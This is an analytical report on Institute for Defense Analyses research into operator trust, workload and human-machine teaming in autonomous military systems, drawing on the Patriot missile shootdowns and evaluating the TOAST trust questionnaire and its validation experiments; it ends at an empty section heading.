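# Institute for Defense Analyses research on operator trust and human-systems integration in autonomous military systems

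## Why military testers measure operator trust

The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) is a nonprofit corporation in Alexandria, Virginia, that advises the US government on security and science policy. It manages three federally funded research and development centres, which are private bodies that do research under long-term government sponsorship. IDA says the first and largest is the Systems and Analyses Center, which works mainly for the office of the defence secretary. The centre's Operational Evaluation Division has nearly 200 researchers, according to IDA's *Operational Evaluation Division*. The division's main sponsor is the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the defence department office that oversees operational tests. In an operational test, the intended users of a military system try it under realistic conditions before anyone decides to field it.

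Congress created DOT&E in 1983. In a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026), members of Congress trace the decision to M16 rifle malfunctions in Vietnam and the failed tests of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. No weapon may enter full production without the office's approval, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank* (2025). In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's civilian staff to 30 and ended its contractor support, including IDA's. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the stoppage disrupted access to test data for about two months. IDA still describes the division as working primarily for DOT&E.

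A few people did most of the trust research. Heather Wojton, an experimental psychologist who later directed the division, led the team that developed TOAST, a nine-item trust questionnaire. She and colleagues including Daniel Porter, a cognitive neuroscientist, and Poornima Madhavan, an engineering psychologist who later worked at the research corporation MITRE, wrote the 2020 paper on it. Caitlan Fealing worked with Porter on a later experiment that used the questionnaire. David Tate wrote about how to argue that an autonomous system deserves trust, and Yosef Razin, a roboticist, wrote about what trust is and how to test for it.

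### Why the operators belong in the test

A weapon's effect depends on how people use it, so tests of the machine alone don't fully measure that effect. Razin and Kristen Alexander, DOT&E's chief learning and artificial intelligence officer, give an example in *Developing AI Trust* (2024). A system performs a task with 93 per cent accuracy, but the task is not the one the operator thinks it is performing, or not the one the operator needs. The system is unsuitable for that user despite its accuracy, and only a trial with the user will reveal the problem.

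Autonomy adds a difficulty that older equipment did not pose. Wojton, Porter and colleagues (2019), in *Operational Testing of Systems with Autonomy*, compare a machine with a recruit. An 18-year-old has, in effect, had years of field testing. A commander can assume that a person who walks on asphalt will manage sand and snow, because people have a general method of walking, but cannot assume the same of a machine. Testers therefore need evidence for each kind of setting, and so do operators, who will form their own view of where the machine works.

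Operational tests come late in development. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that accidents are more likely when operators give feedback only at that stage, after the basic design is set. Human-systems integration, the practice of designing and testing a system together with the people who use it, is meant to begin much earlier.

### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and workload

Trust is an operator's state of mind, a willingness to depend on a system for a goal even though it may fail. Trustworthiness is how far the system deserves that dependence when its intended users operate it in a given setting. Tate's work breaks trustworthiness into conditions that a tester can check. Reliance is the operator's behavior, specifically how often and when they let the system act or accept its output. Workload is the mental and physical demand that a task places on the operator. Trust is calibrated when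 it matches the system's trustworthiness in the current situation.

Suppose an analyst watches drone video with software that marks vehicles. Its marks are right 95% of the time over open desert but only 60% of the time over a town. The analyst has noticed that the software is less trustworthy over the town and doubts its marks there, so trust there is low and well calibrated. Then a colleague falls ill, and the analyst has to watch twice as many feeds. There is no time to check the marks, so the analyst accepts them all. The heavier workload has increased the analyst's reliance on the software without changing their trust in it. A tester who logged only the accepted marks would wrongly conclude that the analyst trusted the software.

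Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, make the same distinction. They point out that a person may rely on an untrustworthy system out of boredom or because the task is too strenuous to do alone. Razin and Alexander add that explanations meant to earn trust can also lead to this kind of reliance. Designers often give operators more information about what a system is doing, but processing it adds to their workload, and operators who cannot absorb it may rely on the system because they have no alternative.

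IDA researchers define trust in different ways. Porter and Fealing, adapting a definition of trust between people, say that a person trusts an automated system by accepting vulnerability out of confidence that the system is capable and reliable enough for the task. Razin and Alexander define trust as giving the system power over some of one's goals, in the belief that one could not have achieved them better alone. The definitions overlap a good deal, and both allow for the chance of failure. They differ on an operator who thinks a system is competent but thinks he is more competent. He could count as trusting the system under Porter and Fealing's definition but not under Razin and Alexander's, which requires him to compare himself with the system.

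Porter and Fealing's account of trust is also narrower than Razin and Alexander's. It bases trust entirely on confidence in the system's capability, which Razin and Alexander treat as one of three bases, along with the expectations that the system will follow laws and norms and that it serves its user's intended goal. A questionnaire about performance would therefore cover most of what Porter and Fealing mean by trust and perhaps a third of what Razin and Alexander mean.

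### The Patriot missile system, 1991 and 2003

Razin and Alexander base their case for measuring trust on the Patriot, a US Army air-defence system that dates from the Cold War. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot; in automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked with the system for some 35 years, records in *Patriot Wars* that the original guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed with ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a human to direct each step of the engagement.

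Razin and Alexander begin with the 1991 Gulf War. On 25 February a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. They link the deaths to misplaced trust, but the official investigation offers little support for that link. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) attributes the failure to an arithmetic error. The computer counted time in tenths of a second and lost some precision when it converted the count for tracking, and the error grew the longer the system ran. After eight hours the radar's search window had shifted by 20 per cent, and after about 20 hours it would no longer cover the target. The battery at Dhahran had run for more than 100 hours, and its window was off by 687 metres.

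No operator at Dhahran chose to trust the machine over contrary evidence. The closest thing to a trust failure was an earlier assumption by Army officials. They had Israeli data on the drift two weeks before the attack but assumed that no crew would run a battery long enough for it to matter. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how many hours was too long. Restarting the system would have cleared the error in about 90 seconds, but the crews didn't know when a restart was needed. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

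The Patriot shootdowns during the 2003 invasion of Iraq fit the argument much better. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 22 March, killing both crew, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot. Razin and Alexander write that the operators had the ability and time to examine the tracks, see that they were not missiles, and either hold fire or destroy the interceptors in flight. They did neither because their training had taught them to trust the system when it reported something unusual.

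Official sources describe the training in almost the same words. Patriot crews learned "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the British summary of the inquiry. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defence secretary, likewise found that the operating protocol was largely automatic and that operators were trained to trust the software.

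The same inquiries list a good many other causes:

- The Tornado's identification transponder, which should have answered the battery's electronic challenge, had a fault unknown to its crew. A reply would have prevented the engagement.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew could not see the wider air picture.
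- The computer's criteria for recognising a radar-homing missile covered types from all over the world, not just the Iraqi threat, and a Tornado descending to land met them.
- The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, and they followed the rules.

That inquiry identified eight contributory factors, and trust was one element of one of them. Ivor Caplin, the British minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said that "no single cause was to blame".

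Accounts of the F/A-18 shootdown disagree on whether the operators could have intervened. In Hawley's account, commanders had put launchers on standby in response to the Tornado's loss, to allow a second look before any shot. Radar interference then produced a false missile track. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and found the aircraft. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) reports a US Central Command summary that differs on the last step. In that summary, two batteries and the command centre each made the same mistake and grew more confident from one another's reports, and the centre then ordered two missiles launched.

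An Army board concluded that there was enough evidence to abort after launch and recommended a reprimand, but Central Command disciplined no one. Hawley calls the board's conclusion hindsight bias and doubts that the crew ever knew they had engaged an F/A-18. The operators seem to have had the controls they needed to stop the shot, but it is much less clear that they had the information. Hawley does agree with Razin and Alexander on the larger point, and names unwarranted reliance on automation as a major contributor to both losses.

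Before the war, testing had covered a few intercept flights against aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft in tracking exercises, and hundreds of simulated aircraft trajectories, according to Razin and Alexander. The war involved some 41,000 coalition sorties, many with features absent from the tests, and nine enemy ballistic missiles to engage. The Defense Science Board puts the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1.

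A hypothetical error rate shows why that ratio matters. If the system mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile once in 10,000 sorties, a test with 500 simulated trajectories would most likely show no errors (the chance is about 95 per cent), while 41,000 sorties would produce about four. With nine real missiles, those four errors would account for nearly a third of all alarms. In the actual war, by Hawley's count, two of the Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft. A crew that based its trust on the test results would have trusted the system far too much in that war.

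More testing would not have been enough. The Defense Science Board notes that the identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises without being robustly repaired, and Hawley reports that operational tests between the wars had produced some of the same kinds of incident. Hawley described the risks of automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. The Army later shortened crew training and assigned less experienced crews to the system.

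### Calibrated trust, not the most trust

Razin and Alexander conclude that testers should not treat high trust as a good result in itself. Too much trust leads to losses like those of 2003, and too little wastes effort because people keep doing by hand what the machine does better. They warn that vendors benefit from trust itself, because it sells systems, and that the defence department's own strategy for responsible AI names trust from warfighters, leaders and the public as its goal. Their civilian example, Tesla, is weaker than their Patriot example. They cite the company's high standing with the public alongside its 91 per cent share of crashes involving self-driving features, but that share does not measure how much any driver trusted the car, and it depends heavily on how many such cars are on the road.

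The Patriot also shows the danger of trusting a system too little. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless it approved each engagement. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time for that, and Hawley judged that the decision took the Patriot out of the fight. No more ballistic missiles came, which he attributes to luck. A crew that insisted on checking every track could be overwhelmed in a mass missile attack. The Defense Science Board thought crews needed to trust the software under heavy missile fire, even though that habit had done harm when friendly aircraft were flying 41,000 sorties.

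Testers cannot interpret a trust score without a performance measure from the same setting, and they need both measures from settings where the system does poorly as well as where it does well. A rise in trust from one software version to the next is an improvement only if performance justifies it. Operators also need time with the system, because their trust after a morning's briefing may be a poor guide to their trust after a month of use. The test must include events the crew does not expect. The Army changed its Patriot training after 2003 and now teaches crews to question the system's output, but Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests of software upgrades, particularly when events did not go as planned.

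## Choosing measures of trust, workload and teamwork for a test

According to Razin and Alexander, more than 60 measures of trust in AI and autonomous systems have been proposed. For *Trust in Automation Measures for Aeromedical Settings* (2024), Ranes, Wilkins and colleagues searched ten years of literature for measures that might suit military aviation. Research scientists graded the quality of the studies, and military pilots judged how well each measure would fit their setting. Ranes and colleagues recommended 28 measures, recommended 23 more with caution and rejected 6. They wanted further research on how even the 28 recommended measures perform in an operational environment. Testers still have to start from the question the test must answer when they choose a measure.

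### What each kind of measure can answer

Testers use questionnaires to measure states of mind like trust, which computer logs don't record directly. The operator usually rates a set of statements on a scale such as 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the tester averages the ratings into a score.

Testers can record reliance directly by logging each time an operator accepts a recommendation, overrides it or switches the system off. To interpret the acceptance rate, they also need to know which recommendations were right. In an invented example, a system makes 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong, and an operator accepts 76 of the right ones and 14 of the wrong ones. The overall acceptance rate of 90 per cent doesn't show that the operator accepted 70 per cent of the errors. If rejecting a wrong recommendation always leads to the right decision, the operator gained 6 right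 decisions by catching errors and lost 4 by rejecting good recommendations. That makes 82 right decisions, compared with 80 from accepting everything. A second operator who accepted all 80 right recommendations and 10 of the wrong ones would have the same acceptance rate but make 90 right decisions.

To tell these two operators apart, the tester must know whether each recommendation was correct and must see enough errors. Twenty errors give only a rough estimate, since an observed rate of 14 in 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 48 to 85 per cent. Better systems make fewer errors, so testers may have to stage some.

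Testers can record physiological signals such as heart rate, pupil size and skin conductance without interrupting the mission. These signals indicate effort or arousal, but a pilot's pulse also rises with heat, fear and hard manoeuvres.

Interviews are the best way to learn about causes. If the logs show that crews who distrust a warning system tend to switch it off, an interviewer can ask why they distrusted it and what prompted them to switch it off. Mission results, such as targets destroyed or survivors found, matter most to a commander but reveal little about causes. A crew can succeed while ignoring a system it distrusts, then fail later when it has no time to do the work by hand.

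### The case against a single method

*A Multi-Method Approach to Evaluating Human-System Interactions during Operational Testing* (Thomas, Wojton and colleagues, 2017) reports that the military judged how well operators and weapon systems worked together almost exclusively by questionnaire. Some test agencies said they also held interviews and focus groups, but typically did so inconsistently and without following accepted practice. Thomas and colleagues partly blame a shortage of expertise. In 2015, 63 per cent of the agencies' professional and technical staff had degrees in the natural sciences, engineering, computing or mathematics, and 1 per cent had degrees in psychology.

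Thomas and colleagues begin their objection with the ways a questionnaire can go wrong. The pool of respondents may leave out part of the population, the sample may differ from the population by chance, and some people may not answer. The questions may be confusing or biased, and respondents may misreport their feelings or read carelessly. Thomas and colleagues think the first two problems matter less in military tests because the operators of a given system have similar training and work in a similar culture. That is reasonable for the first problem, but chance differences between people are still a concern when a test has only ten operators.

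A larger sample reduces random error but doesn't correct the bias from a loaded question. To address that bias, Thomas and colleagues propose triangulation, which means measuring the same thing by two or more methods with different weaknesses. Suppose crews who fail their missions also rate the system as hard to use. Difficulty using the system may explain the failures, or the crews may have given it lower ratings because they had just failed. If those crews also took longer over routine tasks before anything went wrong, the first explanation becomes more likely.

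Using more than one measure matters more in this field because testers commonly accept a 20 per cent risk of declaring an effect where none exists. If two measures were independent, both would give a false alarm only 4 per cent of the time. Measures taken on the same missions are not fully independent, so the real reduction in false alarms is smaller.

### Workload, situation awareness and training

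The usual questionnaire for workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which the psychologists Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. It has six items, one for each of six dimensions:

- mental demand
- physical demand
- temporal demand, or time pressure
- performance, meaning how well respondents think they did
- effort
- frustration

The overall score runs from 0 to 100. In the original procedure, respondents also compare the dimensions in pairs to show which contributed most to their workload, and those choices weight the average. Many users skip that step, and Thomas and colleagues averaged the six ratings without weights.

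DOT&E policy, as Thomas and colleagues summarise it, directs test agencies to use instruments that industry and academia already recognise as valid, including those for workload, and to administer them systematically across test conditions. The NASA Task Load Index, a workload questionnaire, has appeared in more than 1,600 studies over 20 years. People who take it twice get similar scores (a correlation of 0.83), and answers to its six items tend to rise and fall together.

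Specialists in psychological measurement rate the index less highly. It scores 38 out of 100 against the guidelines for developing a scale used by the HRI Scale Database, a George Mason University site on questionnaires for human-robot interaction. The Subjective Workload Assessment Technique, an older three-item alternative, scores 46, and the popular System Usability Scale scores 23. These scores reflect how many of the guidelines each scale's published development met, so a scale can score badly and still give useful results. The site also tells users to read the original papers.

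A more practical weakness is that the index has only one item per dimension. If frustration scores rise between two software versions, a tester has no second frustration item to check the rise against. The average across dimensions is steadier, but a physically exhausting task and a mentally exhausting one can produce the same average and need different remedies.

Thomas and colleagues tried the index alongside a behavioural measure in an operational test of an attack helicopter. Ten pilots flew 22 missions to find and destroy threats. The missions varied in whether pilots had a new threat-detection tool and whether threats were sparse or dense. Each mission used two helicopters with two pilots each. The pilots completed the index after each mission, and the targeting software recorded how long they took to find the first threat. Testers collected 74 of 88 possible questionnaires. The table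 gives detection times in standard deviations from the average because the actual times were sensitive. Negative numbers mean faster than average.

| Threats | Tool | Missions | Mean workload (0–100) | Mean detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Absent | 4 | 24.9 | 1.51 |
| Sparse | Present | 8 | 23.3 | −0.35 |
| Dense | Absent | 4 | 17.7 | −0.64 |
| Dense | Present | 6 | 22.4 | −0.11 |

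Thomas and colleagues conclude that the two measures show the same pattern. Pilots working without the tool had a harder time when threats were sparse than when they were dense, but density made little difference when they had the tool. The tool therefore seemed to help pilots when threats were sparse and hinder them when threats were dense. The likely reason is the display, which showed each possible threat as an icon that the pilot had to select with a cursor to read the details. With many threats, the icons cluttered the screen, and pilots found it easier to look out of the window.

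Reported workload did not closely track detection time. When threats were sparse, the tool cut detection time by almost two standard deviations but lowered reported workload by less than two points. In the accompanying slides, the IDA researchers acknowledge that the workload index alone would imply that the tool had no benefit in this condition. Pilots also reported about 7.6 points more workload by day than by night, although detection times did not differ significantly.

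Detection time also depends on the number of threats, not just on workload. The clock started when the helicopters reached the combat area, and a crew tends to find its first threat sooner when there are more threats, however hard it is working. Comparing missions with high threat density avoids that problem, because the number of threats is similar with and without the tool. In those missions, the tool raised workload by nearly five points and slowed detection by about half a standard deviation. This is the most persuasive result in the study, although it comes from only ten missions.

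The right fix depends on the cause of the problem. Commanders could tell pilots to ignore the tool when threats are dense, or engineers could redesign the icons. The testers had not conducted interviews systematically, so they had only scattered comments to help them choose.

Situation awareness is an operator's grasp of what is going on. A widely used model by the engineer Mica Endsley divides it into three levels: perceiving what is relevant, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. Requirements for military systems often promise to improve situation awareness, but Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), summarised in IDA's *Test Science Research Document Library*, found that operational tests had no standard way of measuring it and that the quality of measurement varied between tests. A common laboratory method is to pause a simulation and question the operator, which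 is hardly possible in a live flight. Armstrong and Sarah Shaffer, another IDA researcher, reviewed the evidence on SALIANT, a method for teams in which observers look for behaviour that indicates awareness, such as passing on a warning.

Training needs its own measure because poor training can look like poor design. An operator who never learned what an icon means will report high workload and perhaps low trust, and a redesign may not help. IDA and the Army's test organisation developed the Operational Assessment of Training Scale (OATS) for this purpose. In its two parts, operators rate whether the training covered what they need in real operations and whether they feel able to use the system effectively afterwards (Vickers, Haga and colleagues, 2022). Both parts record opinions, so a tester who wants to know whether operators can use the system still has to watch them use it.

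### Validated and custom questionnaires

Testers often write their own survey questions, even though the advice is to use a validated scale where one exists. Adam Miller's *Statistical Advantages of Validated Surveys over Custom Surveys* (2024) uses data from recent tests to compare the statistical properties of answers to both kinds. The comparison favours validated surveys, and the differences affect how testers should design a test, including how many people they need, and how they should interpret its results.

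An established scale can be more reliable than a single question written for the test, partly because it has more items. Suppose that any two items on a scale correlate at 0.4. A single item then has a reliability of 0.4, meaning that about 40 per cent of the variation in answers reflects real differences between respondents and the rest is noise. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* such items as 0.4*k* / (1 + 0.4(*k* − 1)), which is 0.67 for three items, 0.80 for six, 0.86 for nine and 0.92 for eighteen. To detect the same difference between two groups, a test that used the single item would need about twice as many people as one that used nine. Going from nine items to eighteen improves reliability much less and takes respondents longer.

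The formula assumes that all the items measure one thing. Researchers check this with factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose answers rise and fall together and treats each group as a sign of one underlying quantity, or factor. A single-factor scale gives one score that is easy to compare across systems. OATS has two parts because training can be relevant and still leave people unable to use the equipment, and a combined score would hide that. But extra factors need extra items and raise the chance of a false finding. If a tester compared two systems on six independent dimensions and accepted a 20 per cent risk of finding a false difference on each, the chance of finding at least one would be 74 per cent.

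Custom questions are still necessary when no existing scale covers the point, such as whether pilots can tell two warning icons apart. DOT&E's *Survey Pre Testing and Administration in OTE* (2017) told testers to try out such questions during planning, before submitting the test plan, and separately from the rehearsal of data collection just before the event. According to DOT&E's *Survey Design Guidance 3.1*, such a trial should show which questions confuse people, whether the format or instructions mislead them and how long the questionnaire takes. If a custom scale is to produce a score, Stephanie Lane's *Vetting Custom Scales* (2018) also calls for evidence that it measures what it is meant to, does so consistently and has the expected number of factors.

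The best time to give a questionnaire depends on what it measures. Workload is specific to a mission, and memory of it fades, so the helicopter pilots completed the index directly after each flight. Questions about training or general usability can wait until the end of the test. Trust may change after a failure or in a new setting, so it can be measured after selected missions. If a tester gave each pilot the six-item workload index, the nine-item TOAST trust questionnaire and the ten-item System Usability Scale after each of eight missions, each pilot would answer 200 items, and tired pilots tend to give the same answer to every item. Giving the workload index after every mission, TOAST after three well-chosen ones and the usability scale once would reduce the total to 85.

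Repeating a questionnaire with the same people also adds less information than asking new people. In another invented example, twelve operators fly four missions each and rate their workload every time, which gives 48 answers. Some people habitually give high ratings and others low ones, so answers from the same person resemble one another. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the usual correction divides the number of answers by 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.5, or 2.5. The 48 answers then carry about as much information on the average workload as 19 independent ones. More missions by the same twelve people would help only slightly, since the equivalent would never exceed 24 however many they flew. Recruiting more operators would help much more.

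Answers carry more information when each person is compared with themselves. If every operator flew two missions with a tool and two without, each person's habits would cancel out. The same 48 answers could then tell analysts as much about the tool's effect as 96 independent ones, provided that the effect was similar for everyone. Thomas and colleagues analysed the helicopter pilots' workload scores with a mixed-effects model, which estimates each person's general tendency along with the effects of the test conditions and can handle pilots who flew different numbers of missions. Simulations by Carter, Wojton and Lane (2019) suggest that, under certain conditions, such models can work with smaller samples than was once thought, if analysts correct for a raised risk of false findings.

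### Measuring a team as a team

IDA researchers argue that measures of one operator or one machine, such as a workload score or an error rate, are not enough when the machine works as a teammate. *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021) defines a person and a machine as a team if they pursue the same goal, both affect the situation and coordinate their actions. A person and a robot that each search half of a disaster zone without coordinating are not a team.

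Their briefing sorts measures into capability (what the team brings to the task), interaction (how its members work together) and performance (the outcome). It applies these categories to the team, the human and the machine in parallel. For example, if testers assess a medic's judgement, they should also assess the robot's decision-making algorithms. The table lists some of the measures.

| | Team | Human | Machine |
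|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Compatible mission knowledge, clear roles | Training, physical fitness | Sensors, software |
| Interaction | Shared situation awareness, transfer of workload | Trust, attention, fatigue | Monitoring of threats, use of processing power |
| Performance | Quality of joint decisions, efficiency | Reliance, error rate | Error rate, timeliness |

The briefing describes a hypothetical rescue in which a drone finds survivors in a collapsed building, a robot pulls them out and a medic treats them. Suppose the drone finds people quickly, the robot lifts them safely and the medic treats them well, but the drone reports survivors in the order it finds them. Each would score well individually, but the worst injured may wait longest, and only a measure of how the three set priorities together would reveal the fault. It is also useful to measure whether workload shifts between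 people, since a machine can make one person's job easier by passing the work to someone else.

The team measures are the new part. Wojton and colleagues list about 25, all derived from earlier research. Wilkins, Sparrow and colleagues (2023), including Wojton, later presented the framework in *A Team-Centric Metric Framework for Testing and Evaluation of Human-Machine Teams*. IDA describes that work as a proposal and mentions no trial on test data. The 2021 briefing nevertheless says the framework can show whether a team is effective in general, beyond the task that testers observed. Supporting that claim would require evidence that team scores from one mission predict results on another, and the briefing offers none.

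Work elsewhere has gone a little further. *Metrics for Human-Robot Team Design* (2022) applied five teamwork measures to a case study of spacecraft maintenance to show what performance measures miss. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) judged that methods for evaluating how human-AI teams cope with unexpected events still needed development and validation. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a review of the field, rates team measures highly for realism but finds that they need complicated data collection and analysis. A tester with a few weeks of range time could not collect all 25 measures. It would be practical to start with those taken directly from time-stamped logs, such as the delay between a drone's report and a robot's response.

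## The TOAST questionnaire and what its scores predict

Trust is one of the human measures in that framework, and IDA built its own questionnaire for it, the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST). Researchers already had a standard twelve-item scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. It is still by far the most common scale in research on people and AI, according to *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025). Its items, which *It makes you think* (2025) reprints in full, ask people whether the system is deceptive, whether it behaves in an underhanded manner and whether they are suspicious of its intent.

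IDA objected that such questions treat machines as if they had human motives. A lecture on TOAST, summarised in the *Proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society 2019 Annual Meeting*, criticised existing scales for attributing intent to fairly simple decision processes. Operators disliked the questions, and the quality of the data suffered. For example, a pilot asked whether a collision-avoidance system is underhanded may choose the lowest rating because the system works well or because the question makes no sense, and the tester cannot tell which.

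### Items and scoring

TOAST has nine statements, which respondents rate from 1 to 7. Higher ratings mean more trust.

| Understanding: "I understand…" | Performance |
|---|---|
| what the system should do | It helps me achieve my goals |
| its limitations | It performs consistently |
| its capabilities | It performs as it should |
| how it executes tasks | I am comfortable relying on its information |
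| | Its responses rarely surprise me |

The understanding items record what operators believe they know, so someone who is confidently wrong about a system's limitations can still score 7. Only one of the nine items, about relying on the system's information, directly addresses willingness to depend on the system. All nine are favourable statements, so an operator who marks 6 for every item without reading looks the same as one who trusts the system. The Jian scale's five unfavourable items make this habit easier to spot.

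Each part's score is the average of its items, and the overall score is the average of all nine. In an invented example, operator A averages 6.5 on understanding and 3.8 on performance, while operator B averages 3.5 and 6.2. Each operator's nine ratings add up to 45, so both have an overall score of 5.0.

The two operators need different remedies. A claims to know the system well and thinks it works badly. The tester should check A's opinion against the performance data, and if A is right, the engineers have something to fix. B thinks the system works well but doesn't claim to know how or where it fails. That is closer to the position of the Patriot crews in 2003. B needs training on the system's limitations, and perhaps a few missions in which it fails.

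### The 2020 validation

Wojton and colleagues tested TOAST on two samples, one of people affiliated with the military and one of civilians. They used confirmatory factor analysis, which checks whether answers group together as the designers predicted. They found the same two factors, understanding and performance, in both samples, which supports reporting a score for each.

Scores on each factor also predicted scores on related measures. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a 2021 review of methods in the field, describes these as existing measures of trust. The TOAST paper's abstract calls the predictions significant but gives no sample sizes or coefficients, and a significant correlation can still be weak. With 200 people, a correlation of 0.14 would be significant but account for only 2 per cent of the variation. The data are public on the Open Science Framework, an online repository.

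Agreement between questionnaires is also weaker evidence than agreement with behaviour, because people who give generous ratings on one questionnaire tend to give them on others too.

### The 2022 reliance experiment

Porter and Fealing tested whether TOAST scores match what people do when they have to make real choices. They recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Of the 419 people who started, 120 quit and the researchers removed five, leaving 294.

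Participants imagined working in a factory where full cartridges go to soldiers and empty casings go to a warehouse for refilling. A simulated aid called Helper could sort the items for them. It was 90 per cent accurate for half the participants and 60 per cent accurate for the rest. In each group, about half read an explanation of how their version of Helper worked, and the others read a text of similar length with no explanation.

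Participants completed TOAST three times, first before training, when they had only read the introduction. In the single trials that followed, they saw up to 60 closed boxes, each with a message about where Helper would send it. They could do nothing and accept the decision, or press a key, wait a second and sort the item themselves. Each correct answer earned a point. They completed TOAST again before the block trials, in which they chose whether to give Helper four boxes at a time or sort all four by hand. They now lost between 1 and 100 points for each error, depending on the block. They completed the third TOAST after these trials. The table gives the average scores.

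| Aid | Score | Before use | After single trials | After block trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate | Understanding | 5.56 | 5.64 | 5.41 |
| 90% accurate | Performance | 5.49 | 5.51 | 5.17 |
| 90% accurate | All nine items | 5.52 | 5.57 | 5.27 |
| 60% accurate | Understanding | 5.67 | 5.51 | 5.33 |
| 60% accurate | Performance | 5.53 | 4.96 | 4.67 |
| 60% accurate | All nine items | 5.59 | 5.20 | 4.96 |

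After the single trials, trust had fallen only among people with the poor aid, mostly in the performance score. This counts in TOAST's favour because its scores reflected a real difference between the two systems, mainly in the part meant to measure it. The two groups' performance scores differed by 0.55 points, a little under half a standard deviation.

The level of the scores is harder to defend. Guessing between the two places to send a box would be right half the time, so an aid that is right 60 per cent of the time is not much better. Its users still rated its performance at 4.96, well above the scale's midpoint of 4. Both groups had rated Helper's performance at about 5.5 before seeing it do anything, so a tester who gave TOAST after only a briefing might get a similar score for almost any system.

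After the block trials, trust fell in both groups by about the same amount. The good aid was as accurate as before, so something other than accuracy lowered its score. Porter and Fealing suggest that a good system sustains trust only when users can decide case by case whether to use it. The penalties may also have mattered. An aid that is 90 per cent accurate makes at least one error in 34 per cent of four-box blocks, and each error could now bring a penalty of up to 100 points. Porter and Fealing propose further trials to distinguish between the two explanations. Until someone runs them, testers should be wary of comparing TOAST scores from missions with different stakes, even for the same system.

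The experiment also measured how soon people settled into a steady pattern of using Helper. On average they did so by trial 15 of 49, although 43 per cent kept the same pattern from the first trial and 12 per cent never settled. Porter and Fealing had expected users of the poor aid to settle sooner, but they report a trend towards settling later (p = .069). They used a one-tailed test, which counts differences in one direction only. A two-tailed test, the right choice for a result that contradicts the prediction, would give a p-value of about .14.

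### What the missing correlation means

Porter and Fealing also predicted that people's final TOAST scores would correlate with their reliance on Helper in the block trials. They found no correlation (r = −0.032, p = .585), and neither part of the questionnaire predicted reliance any better alone. With 294 people, the true correlation for this measure probably lies between about −0.15 and 0.08.

Their measure of reliance was odd, however. For each person they calculated how steeply the choice to sort by hand rose with the penalty for an error. That slope measures sensitivity to penalties, so a participant who gave Helper every block would have a slope of zero, as would one who never used it. The share of work each person gave to Helper would have been a simpler measure. It averaged 61 per cent in the single trials and 42 per cent in the block trials. Porter and Fealing report no correlation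 between that share and TOAST scores. They do note that people with the poor aid sorted by hand more often, so lower trust went with lower reliance at the group level, whether or not it did for individuals.

The bonus rules weakened the link further. Participants with the good aid earned a bonus in this phase only if they had 10 or fewer penalty points. Leaving all 15 blocks to that aid would have resulted in about 110 penalty points on average. A person who correctly believed that Helper was right nine times out of ten therefore had good reason to sort by hand. Only 36 of the 294 participants earned the bonus.

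Each slope must also have been very noisy, because it came from about a dozen yes-or-no choices. Across all participants, the share sorting by hand rose fairly smoothly with the penalty, and a logarithmic curve accounted for 78 per cent of the variation in those averages, but averaging over hundreds of people hides the noise in each person's choices. If only a fifth of the variation in individual slopes were real, a true correlation of −0.3 would shrink to about −0.13, which the data cannot rule out. Porter and Fealing blame the random order of the penalties. One person might face a 50-point penalty first and another a 1-point penalty, and both might give up on Helper at the second block after risking very different amounts.

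So the result is weak evidence that TOAST is unrelated to reliance. But IDA designed the experiment to test the questionnaire against behaviour, and the prediction failed. In April 2022, three months before the report on the experiment, a presentation by Porter and Fealing recommended TOAST for any person using any system, including for predicting when operators would misuse or disuse the system. According to the July report, wide use of TOAST should help researchers predict whether people will accept new systems, but none of the report's results support this.

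The report's main conclusion is that understanding a well-performing system is the key to maintaining trust. However, its group comparisons are all between the good aid and the poor one, and it never compares people who read the explanation with people who did not. That comparison would also have directly tested TOAST's understanding items, since people who have read how a system works should score higher on them.

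Attrition would complicate running the comparison now. Of the 120 people who quit, 63 per cent were in the explained condition. Judging by the final group sizes, about a third of those who started in that condition left, compared with less than a quarter of the others. Those who stayed may have been more patient or more interested, and either trait could affect their trust.

### TOAST and the accuracy of use

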